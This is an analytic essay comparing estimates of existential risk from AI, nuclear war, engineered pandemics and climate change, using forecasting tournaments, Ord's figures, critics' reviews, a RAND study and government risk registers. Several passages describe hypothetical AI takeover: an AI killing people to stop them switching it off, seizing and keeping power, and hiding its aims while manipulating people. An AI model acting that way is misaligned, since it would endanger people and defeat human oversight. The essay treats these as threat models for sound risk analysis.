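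Clancy calls the XPT forecasts the gold standard for estimating the risk of biological catastrophes, but adds that they could still be wrong. They may well be the best available, but the teams did not debate the estimates for pathogens at these two levels of severity, and such debates set the tournament apart from an ordinary survey.

The estimates also changed a good deal between the two surveys, with no recorded explanation. The superforecasters' median for extinction from engineered pathogens fell about tenfold, to 0.01%, while the specialists' median rose slightly. The superforecasters' earlier median must have been about 0.1%, at least as high as their final figure for nuclear weapons.

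### The medians for 2100

The table gives each group's median probability of a catastrophe or extinction by 2100. The domain expert columns show the forecasts of specialists in each hazard, except in the bottom row, which covers all the experts together. The pathogen figures come from the final survey.

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: domain experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: domain experts |
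|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Asteroids and other non-human causes | 0.05% | n/a | 0.0043% | 0.004% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Domain experts ranked AI first for both, though its lead over nuclear weapons was much smaller for catastrophe (12% against 8%) than for extinction. AI's standing therefore rose with the severity of the outcome, as it did in the budgets of 2008 and 2015.

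If the two kinds of pathogen count as one hazard, the superforecasters' estimated chance of a catastrophe from pathogens is 1.8%, not far below their figure for AI. For extinction, combining them makes almost no difference.

The experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same probability of extinction from asteroids and other non-human causes, where the historical record is best. Karger takes this as a sign that the experts were not simply more alarmed about everything. The two groups disagreed mainly about hazards made by humans.

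### Why the leader changes

The participants' written arguments suggest that nuclear weapons rank highest as a cause of mass death because they already exist and the world has come close to nuclear war. Teams disagreed about what history implies, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's account of the nuclear forecasts. Most put the base rate of nuclear catastrophe at zero, because the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons of any size, which gave one or two in 77 years. One team noted that such choices could change the answer by a factor of ten or more. Participants with higher forecasts tended to give more weight to near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis, though nobody could say how close each had come to nuclear war.

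Killing everyone with nuclear weapons is much harder than causing a catastrophe. Many participants thought that even a catastrophe would require either many weapons aimed at cities or a severe nuclear winter, and some ruled out terrorists as a possible cause for that reason. A war between great powers would mostly strike the Northern Hemisphere, and few countries would target the Arctic tundra or a remote Pacific island.

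Sceptics raised the same difficulty about AI. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports their argument that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Other participants answered that an AI might kill people to stop them switching it off, or use up resources they need to live. They listed many possible means, including engineered diseases and technologies nobody has invented yet, and pointed out that an AI might need to succeed only once.

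On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested that AI may have ranked first for extinction because it could deliberately hunt down survivors, which nuclear winter cannot do. The difference is real, but it applies only to an AI that aims to kill everyone and is powerful enough to do it. The superforecasters evidently doubted that most AI catastrophes would be like that, since they thought AI far more likely to kill a tenth of humanity than to kill everyone.

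For pathogens, teams discussed their reasons only for smaller disasters. Several teams noted that, at the historical rate, a natural pathogen had a 20 to 24% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100. The median forecasts were lower, at 3.63% for superforecasters and 8.14% for biorisk specialists, mostly because participants expected modern medicine to keep improving. Many also doubted that states or terrorists would choose engineered diseases over other weapons, because engineered diseases are hard to aim and expensive to develop. A few answered that these drawbacks would not deter a group that wanted to kill as many people as possible.

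### Why pathogens come last within groups

Domain experts seem to rank engineered pathogens above nuclear weapons as an extinction risk in the table, at 1% against 0.55%. But Williams reports that both superforecasters and the experts taken together considered pathogens the least likely of the three to cause either a catastrophe or extinction.

Both can be true because the 1% and the 0.55% come from different people. Suppose the nuclear specialists gave nuclear weapons 0.55% and pathogens 0.3%, while the biorisk specialists gave nuclear weapons 2% and pathogens 1%. Each group would then rank pathogens below nuclear weapons. But a table that took each figure from the relevant specialists would show 1% for pathogens and 0.55% for nuclear weapons, an order that neither group believed in. (The 0.3% and the 2% are invented.)

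The groups differed this much even on a single hazard. The median estimate for extinction from nuclear weapons was 0.19% among 44 experts from other fields, 0.55% among the 13 nuclear specialists, and 0.7% among 14 general experts on existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* also reports that participants who gave high estimates for one hazard tended to give high estimates for the others. The gap between 1% and 0.55% could therefore reflect who answered each question more than any difference between the hazards.

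Williams says that domain experts also ranked pathogens last. That is true for catastrophe, where the estimated risk from engineered and natural pathogens combined is well below that from nuclear weapons. For extinction, it contradicts the published medians, unless she means something other than each expert group's estimate for its own hazard.

The specialist samples are too small to settle the order. Only seven of the 14 biorisk specialists who answered the first survey also answered the last. Their median for engineered pathogens, 1%, is the fourth highest of those seven answers, and two or three different respondents could have changed it a lot. There were only 13 nuclear specialists. The superforecasters' ranking has a firmer basis, since 88 of them answered the questions on AI and nuclear weapons and more than 70 answered those on pathogens.

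### AI's share of the total

The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI is 38% of their median for extinction from any cause. For experts the share is roughly 50%, but the two medians behind it come from different groups: 29 AI specialists gave the 3% for AI, and experts in every field gave the 6% for any cause. Such figures can be inconsistent. For catastrophe, the specialists' 12% for AI and 8% for nuclear weapons already add up to the 20% total, and the two kinds of pathogen bring the sum to almost 24%.

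The superforecasters' medians for the five named causes of extinction, by contrast, sum to 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. AI makes up 81% of that sum. Depending on what the missing 0.53% represents, AI's share is either well below or well above the 60% it has in Ord's budget.

Superforecasters may have thought most of the risk came from hazards outside the list, such as climate change or technologies that do not exist yet. AI's share would then be 38%. But the organisers asked about the total separately, and the medians for separate hazards need not add up to it. Some participants may also have written 1% because it is a natural way to say "very unlikely".

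The catastrophe forecasts make the first explanation look doubtful. In those forecasts, the named causes sum to almost 8% out of a total of 9.05%, which leaves about 1% for everything else. If unlisted hazards had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 0.5% chance of causing extinction, half of the catastrophes they caused would kill everyone, a much higher share than for AI. Some unknown technology might be that deadly, but it seems more likely that much of the gap comes from how people answer questions about very small probabilities. If so, AI's share of the superforecasters' extinction risk is a good deal higher than 38%.

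AI's share of the catastrophe risk is easier to state. It is 24% of the superforecasters' total, against 44% for nuclear weapons.

### Comparison with Ord

Ord and the superforecasters roughly agree on how much more dangerous nuclear weapons are than natural hazards (10 times for Ord, 17 times for the superforecasters), but not on how much more dangerous AI is than nuclear weapons. Hadshar writes that they agree on both ratios, and puts each at roughly ten to one.

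| Ratio | Superforecasters (extinction) | Domain experts (extinction) | Ord (existential catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI to nuclear weapons | 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| AI to engineered pathogens | 38 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Nuclear weapons to engineered pathogens | 7 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 33 |

Both groups in the tournament gave AI a much smaller lead over nuclear weapons than Ord did, but for different reasons. The superforecasters' figure for nuclear weapons, 0.074%, is close to Ord's 0.1%, but their figure for AI is about 1/26 of his and their figure for engineered pathogens is less than 1/300 of his. The domain experts' figures for AI and engineered pathogens are each about a third of Ord's, so the ratio between them is the same as his, but their figure for nuclear weapons is more than five times his.

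This last disagreement is larger than it looks, because the nuclear specialists' figure is higher than Ord's even though it covers a narrower outcome over a shorter period. For AI, the different definitions could explain part of the gap, since the tournament's extinction figures exclude scenarios in which an AI takes permanent control but lets people live. Forecasters might have given AI a larger share if the tournament had asked about existential catastrophe.

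### How secure AI's lead is

AI ranks first for extinction if the same group's estimates are used for every hazard, whichever group that is. It falls below nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens if the superforecasters' estimate for AI (0.38%) is compared with the nuclear specialists' estimate for nuclear weapons (0.55%) and the biorisk specialists' estimate for engineered pathogens (1%). This mixture is hard to justify, though, because it combines the less worried group's figure for AI with the more worried groups' figures for the other hazards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, so the record so far does not clearly favour either group.

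The superforecasters' estimate for AI also depends on which of them are included. Their median probability of extinction from AI was 0.225% among the 78 who answered the AI questions in the final survey, but 0.088% among the 16 with the best reciprocal scores, slightly above the whole group's figure for nuclear weapons. The five experts in the top fifth of their own group gave 0.24%, less than a tenth of the median for all AI specialists.

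People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates for every hazard, so their lower figures for AI do not show that they ranked another hazard above it. It is also unclear how much more their estimates should be trusted. Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers; the two groups predicted experts' answers about equally well. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small community who have discussed forecasts with one another at length, so their advantage may come from knowing each other.

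AI's lead grows when forecasters assume that powerful AI will arrive within a few decades. Participants in the final survey were asked to assume that by 2070 artificial general intelligence existed, in the form of AI that could cheaply replace human labour or that had transformed the world as much as such AI would. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225% to 1%, more than thirteen times their figure for nuclear weapons, and the AI specialists' median rose from 2% to 6%. The survey did not define extinction as carefully as the tournament had. Even with this assumption, superforecasters thought extinction very unlikely, and their median was a sixth of the specialists'.

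All of these numbers are very small, and Karger stresses that nobody yet knows how best to obtain forecasts of such unlikely events. In a companion survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of percentages. A commenter on the institute's announcement asked whether the experts' figures for AI might partly result from the percentage format. An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had been a surprise but expected it to be weaker among the tournament's participants, because experts mostly had settled views already and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

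If the question format inflated the answers, it could easily have raised the smallest figures most, because someone who thinks in whole percentages would struggle to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. AI's lead over the other hazards would then be larger than the medians suggest. Raising every answer by the same factor would not change the order or the ratios.

### How participants would spend money

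Before and after the tournament, the organisers also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 for avoiding existential risk among the hazards, and how they would divide the time of 100 new researchers with general skills. In both surveys, superforecasters and experts each gave AI the largest share of the money and of the researchers' time.

For a third question, experts and superforecasters divided $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything to avoid catastrophes. Experts again gave AI the most, as did superforecasters in the first survey, but in the final survey superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second. Both groups also gave AI a smaller percentage on this question than on the other two.

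Hadshar suggests that participants thought AI risk was underfunded in 2022 relative to nuclear risk. An extra $10,000 does the most good where existing spending falls furthest short of what is needed, while the $50 billion question is only about how much each hazard needs, regardless of existing spending. The superforecasters could therefore believe that nuclear risk deserves more money in total but that the next dollar should go to AI.

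The wording may also have contributed. The $10,000 question mentioned existential risk, for which superforecasters ranked AI first, and the $50 billion question mentioned catastrophic risk, for which they ranked nuclear weapons first. Participants who took each term literally would have produced much the same pattern without considering earlier spending.

On either reading, the answers are a poor guide to which hazard participants thought most probable. Hadshar notes that the best use of money also depends on whether a problem can be solved, since spending on a large risk is pointless if nobody can reduce it. If the first reading is right, a large rise in AI safety spending after 2022 could shift the next dollar to nuclear risk even if nobody changed their forecasts.

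## The case that AI is ranked too high

People who think AI is ranked too high usually consider another hazard more pressing. Nuclear weapons exist, plagues have killed large shares of populations, and the climate is already warming, while an AI catastrophe on that scale is still a prediction. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?*, a data scientist's article about Ord's total risk estimate, describes climate change, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens as big issues, and rogue AI and large asteroids as less concerning.

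The data scientist objects to the lack of evidence. People can check a weather forecaster's 1 in 6 chances of rain by seeing whether it rains on about one in six of those days, but they can't check a forecast of extinction that way. The nearest substitute is a record of similar events. In 2022 Jean-Marc Salotti used the history of impacts on the moon to estimate the chance of an extinction-sized asteroid strike in the next century at about 1 in 300 million, 300 times lower than Ord's figure for asteroids. AI has no such record, so Ord's 1 in 10 for AI remains a personal starting point.

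That is a good reason to distrust the number, but it doesn't by itself justify ranking AI lower. The data scientist's own much lower ranking of AI is as much a personal judgment as Ord's. Anyone who proposes a different order has to support it with arguments about particular hazards.

### Nuclear war

The case for ranking nuclear war above AI starts with how often nuclear war has nearly happened. Tegmark (2015), in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, guesses that one would most likely begin through an accident or a misunderstanding. The causes of past close calls include computer malfunctions, power failures, faulty intelligence, a navigation error and a bomber crash. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov received an alert that the United States was attacking the Soviet Union and decided not to pass it to his superiors. During the Cuban missile crisis, Vasili Arkhipov may have single-handedly prevented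 a Soviet nuclear attack. Submarine-launched missiles can reach most silos in 7 to 13 minutes, so someone in Petrov's position may have very little time to think.

The political safeguards have also weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without a treaty cap for the first time in more than half a century. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. The treaty had been failing for years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed, and President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. Putin offered to keep to the limits for one more year, but President Trump did not take up the offer and asked for a new treaty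 that would include China, which refused.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes the standard yearly count of nuclear warheads. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (SIPRI, 2026) gives a world total of about 12,187 in January 2026, with 9,745 in military stockpiles and between 2,100 and 2,200 on high alert. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the usable stockpile was about 130 warheads larger than SIPRI had estimated a year earlier. According to SIPRI's summary of that chapter, the overall total is still falling because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired weapons. But dismantlement is slowing, and SIPRI expects the total to start rising in the coming years. China, with about 620 warheads, is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, and in March 2026 President Macron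 announced an increase in France's.

Diplomats have had little success in reversing this. In May 2026 a third consecutive conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*). On 19 November 2026 the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), considers the promise useful but far from enough. He notes that those three countries, Britain and France have held formal talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament,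 and that negotiations to replace New START have not begun.

Some evidence points the other way. The Public's Radio's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no limits on nuclear weapons* found few experts who expected an immediate build-up, partly because of the cost. The United States already expects to spend about a trillion dollars over a decade on upgrading its existing weapons. The world also has about a fifth as many nuclear weapons as it did at the mid-1980s peak, which Tegmark puts at around 63,000.

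The near misses and lapsed treaties support the claim that nuclear war is more likely than an AI catastrophe. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament agreed, putting the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity at 4% for nuclear war and about 2% for AI. The near misses and lapsed treaties are much weaker evidence that nuclear war is the more likely *existential* catastrophe. That risk is the chance of a war multiplied by the chance that the war permanently destroys humanity's future, and they bear mostly on the first.

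The tournament's medians show how much the ranking depends on the chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction. Dividing the superforecasters' extinction figures by their catastrophe figures implies that about 1 nuclear catastrophe in 54 would lead to extinction, compared with 1 AI catastrophe in 6. If the nuclear ratio stayed the same, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe would have to rise from 4% to about 21% before nuclear weapons matched AI as a cause of extinction. For the specialists, it would have to rise from 8% to about 44%. An expired treaty and 130 extra warheads are not enough to justify a rise that large since 2022, though stronger evidence could.

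On Ord's figures, a higher chance of nuclear war may not be enough to raise its existential risk to that of AI. Suppose he put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, an invented figure. His 1 in 1,000 estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war would then imply that 2% of such wars are existential catastrophes. Even if war were certain, the existential risk from it would be 2%, a fifth of his figure for AI.

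Anyone who ranks nuclear war first has to make an argument about its aftermath. Denkenberger, whose estimate adds up to about 25% over a century, assumes that a war would do far more lasting damage than Ord expects. Tegmark argues that scientists know too little about nuclear winter for anyone to claim that arsenals are small enough to guarantee the survival of most humans. He may be right, but a war that killed most people could still leave hundreds of millions alive, and the question would then be whether they could rebuild.

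Tegmark also mentions guesses about the chance that humanity wipes itself out in any given year, which range from 1 in 10,000 to more than 1%. At a constant rate, even the lowest guess gives about 1% a century, ten times Ord's figure for nuclear war. But he offers no argument for any of them, and a list of near misses can't justify them, because each incident came close to war at most, and a war would not necessarily have wiped out humanity.

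### Climate change

Climate change has a weaker claim to first place, and those who stress its dangers usually argue only that its worst cases have been studied too little to justify ranking it low. Luke Kemp and colleagues made this case in *Climate Endgame* (2022), arguing that researchers had neglected extreme warming and the ways in which one failure could set off another. Failed harvests, for example, might lead to hunger, migration and war, and the combined damage might overwhelm societies that could have absorbed each part separately.

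If researchers have neglected the ways climate change could cause extinction, the lack of a known route is less reassuring than it is for nuclear war, whose effects scientists have studied for decades.

Those who rank AI first can answer, as Ord did in 2024, that extreme warming has become less likely. Ord explains that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by only about 1.2°C if nothing else changed, and that most of the uncertainty comes from feedbacks such as water vapour and clouds. Scientists narrowed that uncertainty after some forty years of little progress.

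This answer addresses heat better than it addresses cascades. A cascade might start at a moderate temperature if the societies involved were fragile enough, and we can't infer their fragility from a narrower range for warming. Cascades also complicate the ranking because their last step is often another hazard, such as a nuclear war. Climate change is then a risk factor, which raises the probability of other catastrophes without being one itself. Even if the climate estimate included all these indirect effects, at Ord's upper guess of 1 percentage point, climate change would rank above nuclear war but far below AI.

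To bring climate change level with AI, a critic would have to show that cascades are at least ten times as dangerous as Ord's upper figure, or that AI is much less dangerous than he thinks. Neglect of the subject makes the climate estimate less certain, but further study could lower the estimate as well as raise it, so neglect gives no reason to expect cascades to be that dangerous.

### Pandemics

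Pandemics have the worst record of mass death of any hazard near the top of the budgets. The Black Death killed up to half the population in parts of Europe. In sixteenth-century Mesoamerica, epidemics and invasion together reduced some populations by as much as 90%. Ord puts Covid-19's death toll above 25 million and says credible investigations are about evenly split on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory.

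Critics argue that engineered pathogens pose a danger that requires no future breakthrough. Scientists already alter pathogens to study them, and pathogens already escape from laboratories, whereas Ord's main AI scenario needs a machine that nobody had built when he wrote *The Precipice*. It therefore seems odd to rank AI above engineered pathogens.

But Fodor points out in his review of Ord's book that neither the Black Death nor the Mesoamerican epidemics ended civilisation in the places they struck. Losing 90% of the world's population would still leave about 800 million people. Existing techniques may be enough to cause a terrible pandemic, but Fodor doubts they are enough to cause extinction. If he is right, the pandemic scenario needs a breakthrough too.

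Defences can also improve along with the danger. Ord notes that research on cleaner air and genetic sequencing helps defenders without helping attackers. Someone who ranks AI first might add that a disease does not plan around the people fighting it, as a capable AI could. (The people who release a disease can plan, of course, so the contrast is not complete.)

Of the three hazards compared with AI, pandemics still come closest. Ord and the tournament's specialists both put their risk at a third of AI's. The specialists' medians imply that about one in three catastrophes caused by engineered pathogens would kill everyone, a slightly higher proportion than for AI, though few biorisk specialists answered. The superforecasters' medians imply about one in 80. A modest change to either of the specialists' estimates would therefore rank pandemics above AI, while the superforecasters' estimates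 would have to change by a very large amount.

### Fodor's and Thorstad's objections to the estimates

Fodor's review re-estimates Ord's two largest named risks by breaking each into steps. He complains that Ord never explains how he reached his numbers, so nobody can examine them. Fodor's own numbers are also guesses, which he asks readers not to take very seriously, but they show where he disagrees with Ord.

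For engineered pandemics he multiplies five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

- a pathogen capable of causing extinction is possible at all (1%)
- making it becomes feasible within a century (10%)
- somebody produces and releases it (20%)
- public health measures fail in every major country (10%)
- treatments and vaccines come too late (10%)

The product is 0.0002%, or 1 in 500,000, compared with Ord's 1 in 30. Fodor argues mainly that very few groups want to kill everyone, and that a state could not use a disease that could do so as a deterrent, because proving it had one would help other countries prepare. Fodor also argues that as biological techniques spread, many more people will use them to prevent disease than to cause it.

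For AI he multiplies four:

- AI that outperforms people at essentially everything arrives within a century (50%)
- it gains the power to take over (10%)
- it has a reason to (10%)
- it kills everyone or keeps control for good (10%)

Fodor puts the existential risk from AI at 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, against Ord's 1 in 10. He doubts that intelligence alone brings power. Ord cites Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan as individuals who gained control of much of the world, but Fodor replies that they did so largely by taking over existing organisations and winning people's loyalty, which he thinks a machine without a body would find hard. He also thinks Ord assumes that an AI would relentlessly maximise a fixed reward, whereas people often settle for what is good enough. An AI that could take over the world could presumably also change its mind, so its rule might not be permanent.

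Fodor did not revise Ord's other estimates. The table shows where AI ranks with Fodor's two figures if the others are left unchanged.

| Estimates used | AI's probability | AI's rank | AI's share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's for every hazard | 10% | 1st | 53% |
| Fodor's for pandemics only | 10% | 1st | 64% |
| Fodor's for AI only | 0.05% | 7th | 0.6% |
| Fodor's for both | 0.05% | 6th | 0.9% |

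Accepting only Fodor's argument about pandemics raises AI's share of the risk from 53% to 64%, because it removes the largest named risk after AI. A critic who thinks people exaggerate existential risk in general may therefore increase AI's share by disputing the pandemic estimate first. Fodor's estimates make existential catastrophe from AI 250 times as likely as from engineered pandemics, compared with three times in Ord's.

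AI falls in Ord's ranking only when Fodor's estimate for AI replaces Ord's. It then ranks below nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, each of which Ord puts at 0.1%. But this ranking combines Fodor's estimate for AI with estimates for everything else from Ord, who is less sceptical. Someone applying Fodor's standards might also lower the nuclear and climate estimates, and his review doesn't show where AI would then rank.

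Fodor's pandemic figure covers only extinction, while his AI figure also includes permanent domination by a machine. A pandemic that left survivors who never rebuilt would count in Ord's pandemic estimate but not in Fodor's, so Fodor's reduction of that estimate looks larger than it is.

Long chains of small probabilities are sensitive to modest errors. If each of Fodor's three 10% steps for AI were really 30%, the result would be 1.35%, 27 times his estimate. Tripling all five pandemic steps would multiply the pandemic estimate by 243. Part of AI's 250-to-1 lead over pandemics may reflect the extra step in the pandemic chain.

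AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied to Fodor with his own estimates. He gave such AI an 80% chance of arriving. He objected to the assumption that a single system would seize power, since he expected many AI systems to exist at once. He therefore merged the two middle steps into one, in which a large fraction of those systems have a motive to take power and succeed in doing so together, and gave that a 10% chance. He put the last step at 99% because he saw little reason to hope that an AI hostile enough to subjugate humanity would later relent. Multiplying these estimates gives about 8%, close to Ord's figure. With Ord's other estimates unchanged, AI would still rank first, with 47% of the sum of the estimates.

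Some of Fodor's doubts have become outdated since 2020. He thought that deep learning did not generalise beyond particular tasks, and that success at video games meant little because games have a clear score. Shah bet that within five years AI would work well in areas with no clear measure of success, and in March 2023 he added a note that systems such as ChatGPT had shown this. But that evidence mainly affects the first step of Fodor's argument, to which he had already given a 50% probability. Raising that to 100% would only double his total, to 0.1%, the same as for nuclear war. Fodor and Shah mostly disagree about whether AI would seek, gain and keep power.

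In *Exaggerating the Risks*, a series of posts on his blog, the philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly that well-known estimates for climate change, biological risks and AI are far higher than the published arguments for them can support. The series mainly criticizes those arguments rather than offering a new estimate for each risk, so it doesn't produce a new ranking. Dividing every estimate by a hundred would make the total risk much smaller but leave AI's share the same. AI falls in the ranking only if its estimate deserves a larger cut than the others. One possible reason to think it does is that the least certain estimate in a ranking tends to be the most inflated.

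### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined the objection that an AI might have no practical way to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread.

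They considered three means, the first of which was nuclear war. They concluded that it would probably leave some people alive. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all the world's farmland.

The second was disease, which they judged a plausible route to extinction. The main obstacle for an AI would be reaching communities that isolated themselves once the pandemic began. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover.

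The third was climate change. Faster warming from carbon dioxide would not be enough to cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make much more powerful greenhouse gases, and the team calculated that an amount weighing less than a year's plastic production could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to organise their manufacture without international monitors noticing.

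Vermeer's team also thought an AI could cause human extinction only if it met four conditions. It would need to adopt extinction as a goal, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after society collapsed. None of the scenarios could happen by accident. But the team thought somebody could plausibly build an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps without meaning to, and Vermeer concludes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill everyone.

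The RAND study gives critics of the ranking only limited support. It found that it would be very hard for AI to cause human extinction, but not impossible, and it gave no probability. Its findings also weaken the case for nuclear war and climate change as extinction risks at least as much as the case for AI. If an AI with every warhead in the world could not kill everyone, neither could a war between Russia and the United States, and if carbon dioxide alone cannot make the Earth uninhabitable, ordinary climate change can also be left out of an estimate of extinction risk. Of the three means of extinction the study considered, only disease remains a serious competitor to AI without an unusual and deliberate manufacturing campaign. Someone who accepted all of RAND's conclusions might lower their estimate of AI's probability of causing extinction and still put AI further ahead of nuclear war.

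The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It objects that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. It also argues that RAND overlooks how takeovers usually happen, since conquerors seldom kill everyone they want to rule. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. An AI might likewise need to kill very few people to take control, and could then cause extinction by any means, over any length of time.

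The Dutch example exaggerates how easy this would be, because the Netherlands faced an invading army and not just one air raid. An AI would need a comparable force, or enough people willing to act for it. The Observatory suggests that an AI could hire such people or manipulate their beliefs, but admits that this is speculative. A commenter complained that the reply changes the subject, since RAND had asked about methods of extinction. The commenter also argued that even a very intelligent AI would have only a limited set of tools, and wanted a concrete plan that RAND had overlooked.

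The complaint is fair if the ranking counts only extinction. If it counts all existential catastrophes, the Observatory's argument matters even if nobody can produce the plan, because permanent control by an AI would count even if people survived. RAND's finding that people are hard to kill off doesn't show that an AI would struggle to control them. To lower AI's place in that ranking, a critic would have to show that AI is unlikely to gain control or to keep it, as Fodor tried to do.

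## AI in government risk registers, global risk reports and the Doomsday Clock

The people who compile official lists of risks are mostly answering a different question from the one Ord and the forecasters answered. They want to know what a country should prepare for in the next few years, or what officials and executives worry about. A hazard can matter a great deal on either count without threatening humanity's future. The lists therefore support the critics less than they might seem to, even though none of the best-known ones puts AI first overall and Britain's register of national emergencies doesn't score it at all.

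### The United Kingdom's National Risk Register

The British government's *National Risk Register 2026* (UK Government, 2026) is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It covers 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios. According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026), officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, meaning the worst plausible version, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then place it on a grid with five levels of impact, from minor to catastrophic, and five of likelihood (below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%).

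Likelihood means the chance that the scenario happens at least once in the period, according to the government's *Risk assessments* page for an earlier edition. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious acts such as cyber attacks, because those threats change faster. The impact score depends on the most severe consequences in seven areas, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and international order. Panels of experts from universities, industry and charities challenge the results.

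Two risks are in the worst position on the grid, with a catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5–25%. One is a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, in which up to half the population falls ill. The other is a failure of water infrastructure that cuts off drinking water. A nuclear miscalculation that does not involve Britain or its allies is one level lower for impact, with a likelihood of 1–5%.

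AI is not on the grid because the government classes it as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Climate change and antimicrobial resistance are also classed as chronic. Only acute risks, which are sudden events with a clear beginning and end, get an impact score from 1 to 5. A separate document, the *Chronic risks analysis* (UK Government, 2025), describes 26 chronic risks under seven themes. AI is one of four risks under technology and cyber security, along with cyber threats, reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of a few global technology companies.

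AI can still affect the register's grid indirectly, because officials must show how chronic risks make acute ones worse whenever they update the register. The guide gives the example of cyber attacks, which AI can automate, speed up and make possible for less skilled people.

This classification suits job losses or a slow decline in trust better than the scenario behind most existential-risk estimates, in which an AI system escapes human control. Such an escape could cause a sudden emergency, which is how the government defines an acute risk. In February 2026 the government was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next register would include such scenarios. In a reply recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said that the science and technology department keeps a separate AI risk register that covers them, but he did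 not promise to add them to the national one.

The government added seven risks in July: a digital resilience failure, two kinds of disruption to data infrastructure, a cyber attack on water supplies, interference in democracy, disruption to the criminal justice system and accidental damage to the gas network (Defence Online, 2026). None of them is a loss of control over AI. Officials do track the scenario that worries Ord most, but the public grid doesn't show how they think it compares with a pandemic.

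The Government Office for Science looks further ahead. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes several possible futures for policymakers to plan against, and opens with a notice that it is not a statement of policy.

### The American assessment of global catastrophic risk

The United States has an assessment much closer in subject to Ord's. In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. The Act defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, which excludes permanent dystopia. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide.

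The department gave the work to a research centre run by RAND, whose *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the unclassified research on six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Besides deaths, it considered damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of basic human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings, so a disaster that killed few people but brought society to a halt could qualify as a catastrophe.

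Willis and colleagues do not rank the six hazards. They give likelihoods where they can, but the figures for different hazards are hard to compare:

| Hazard | Likelihood reported |
|---|---|
| AI | "Deeply uncertain"; depends on human decisions |
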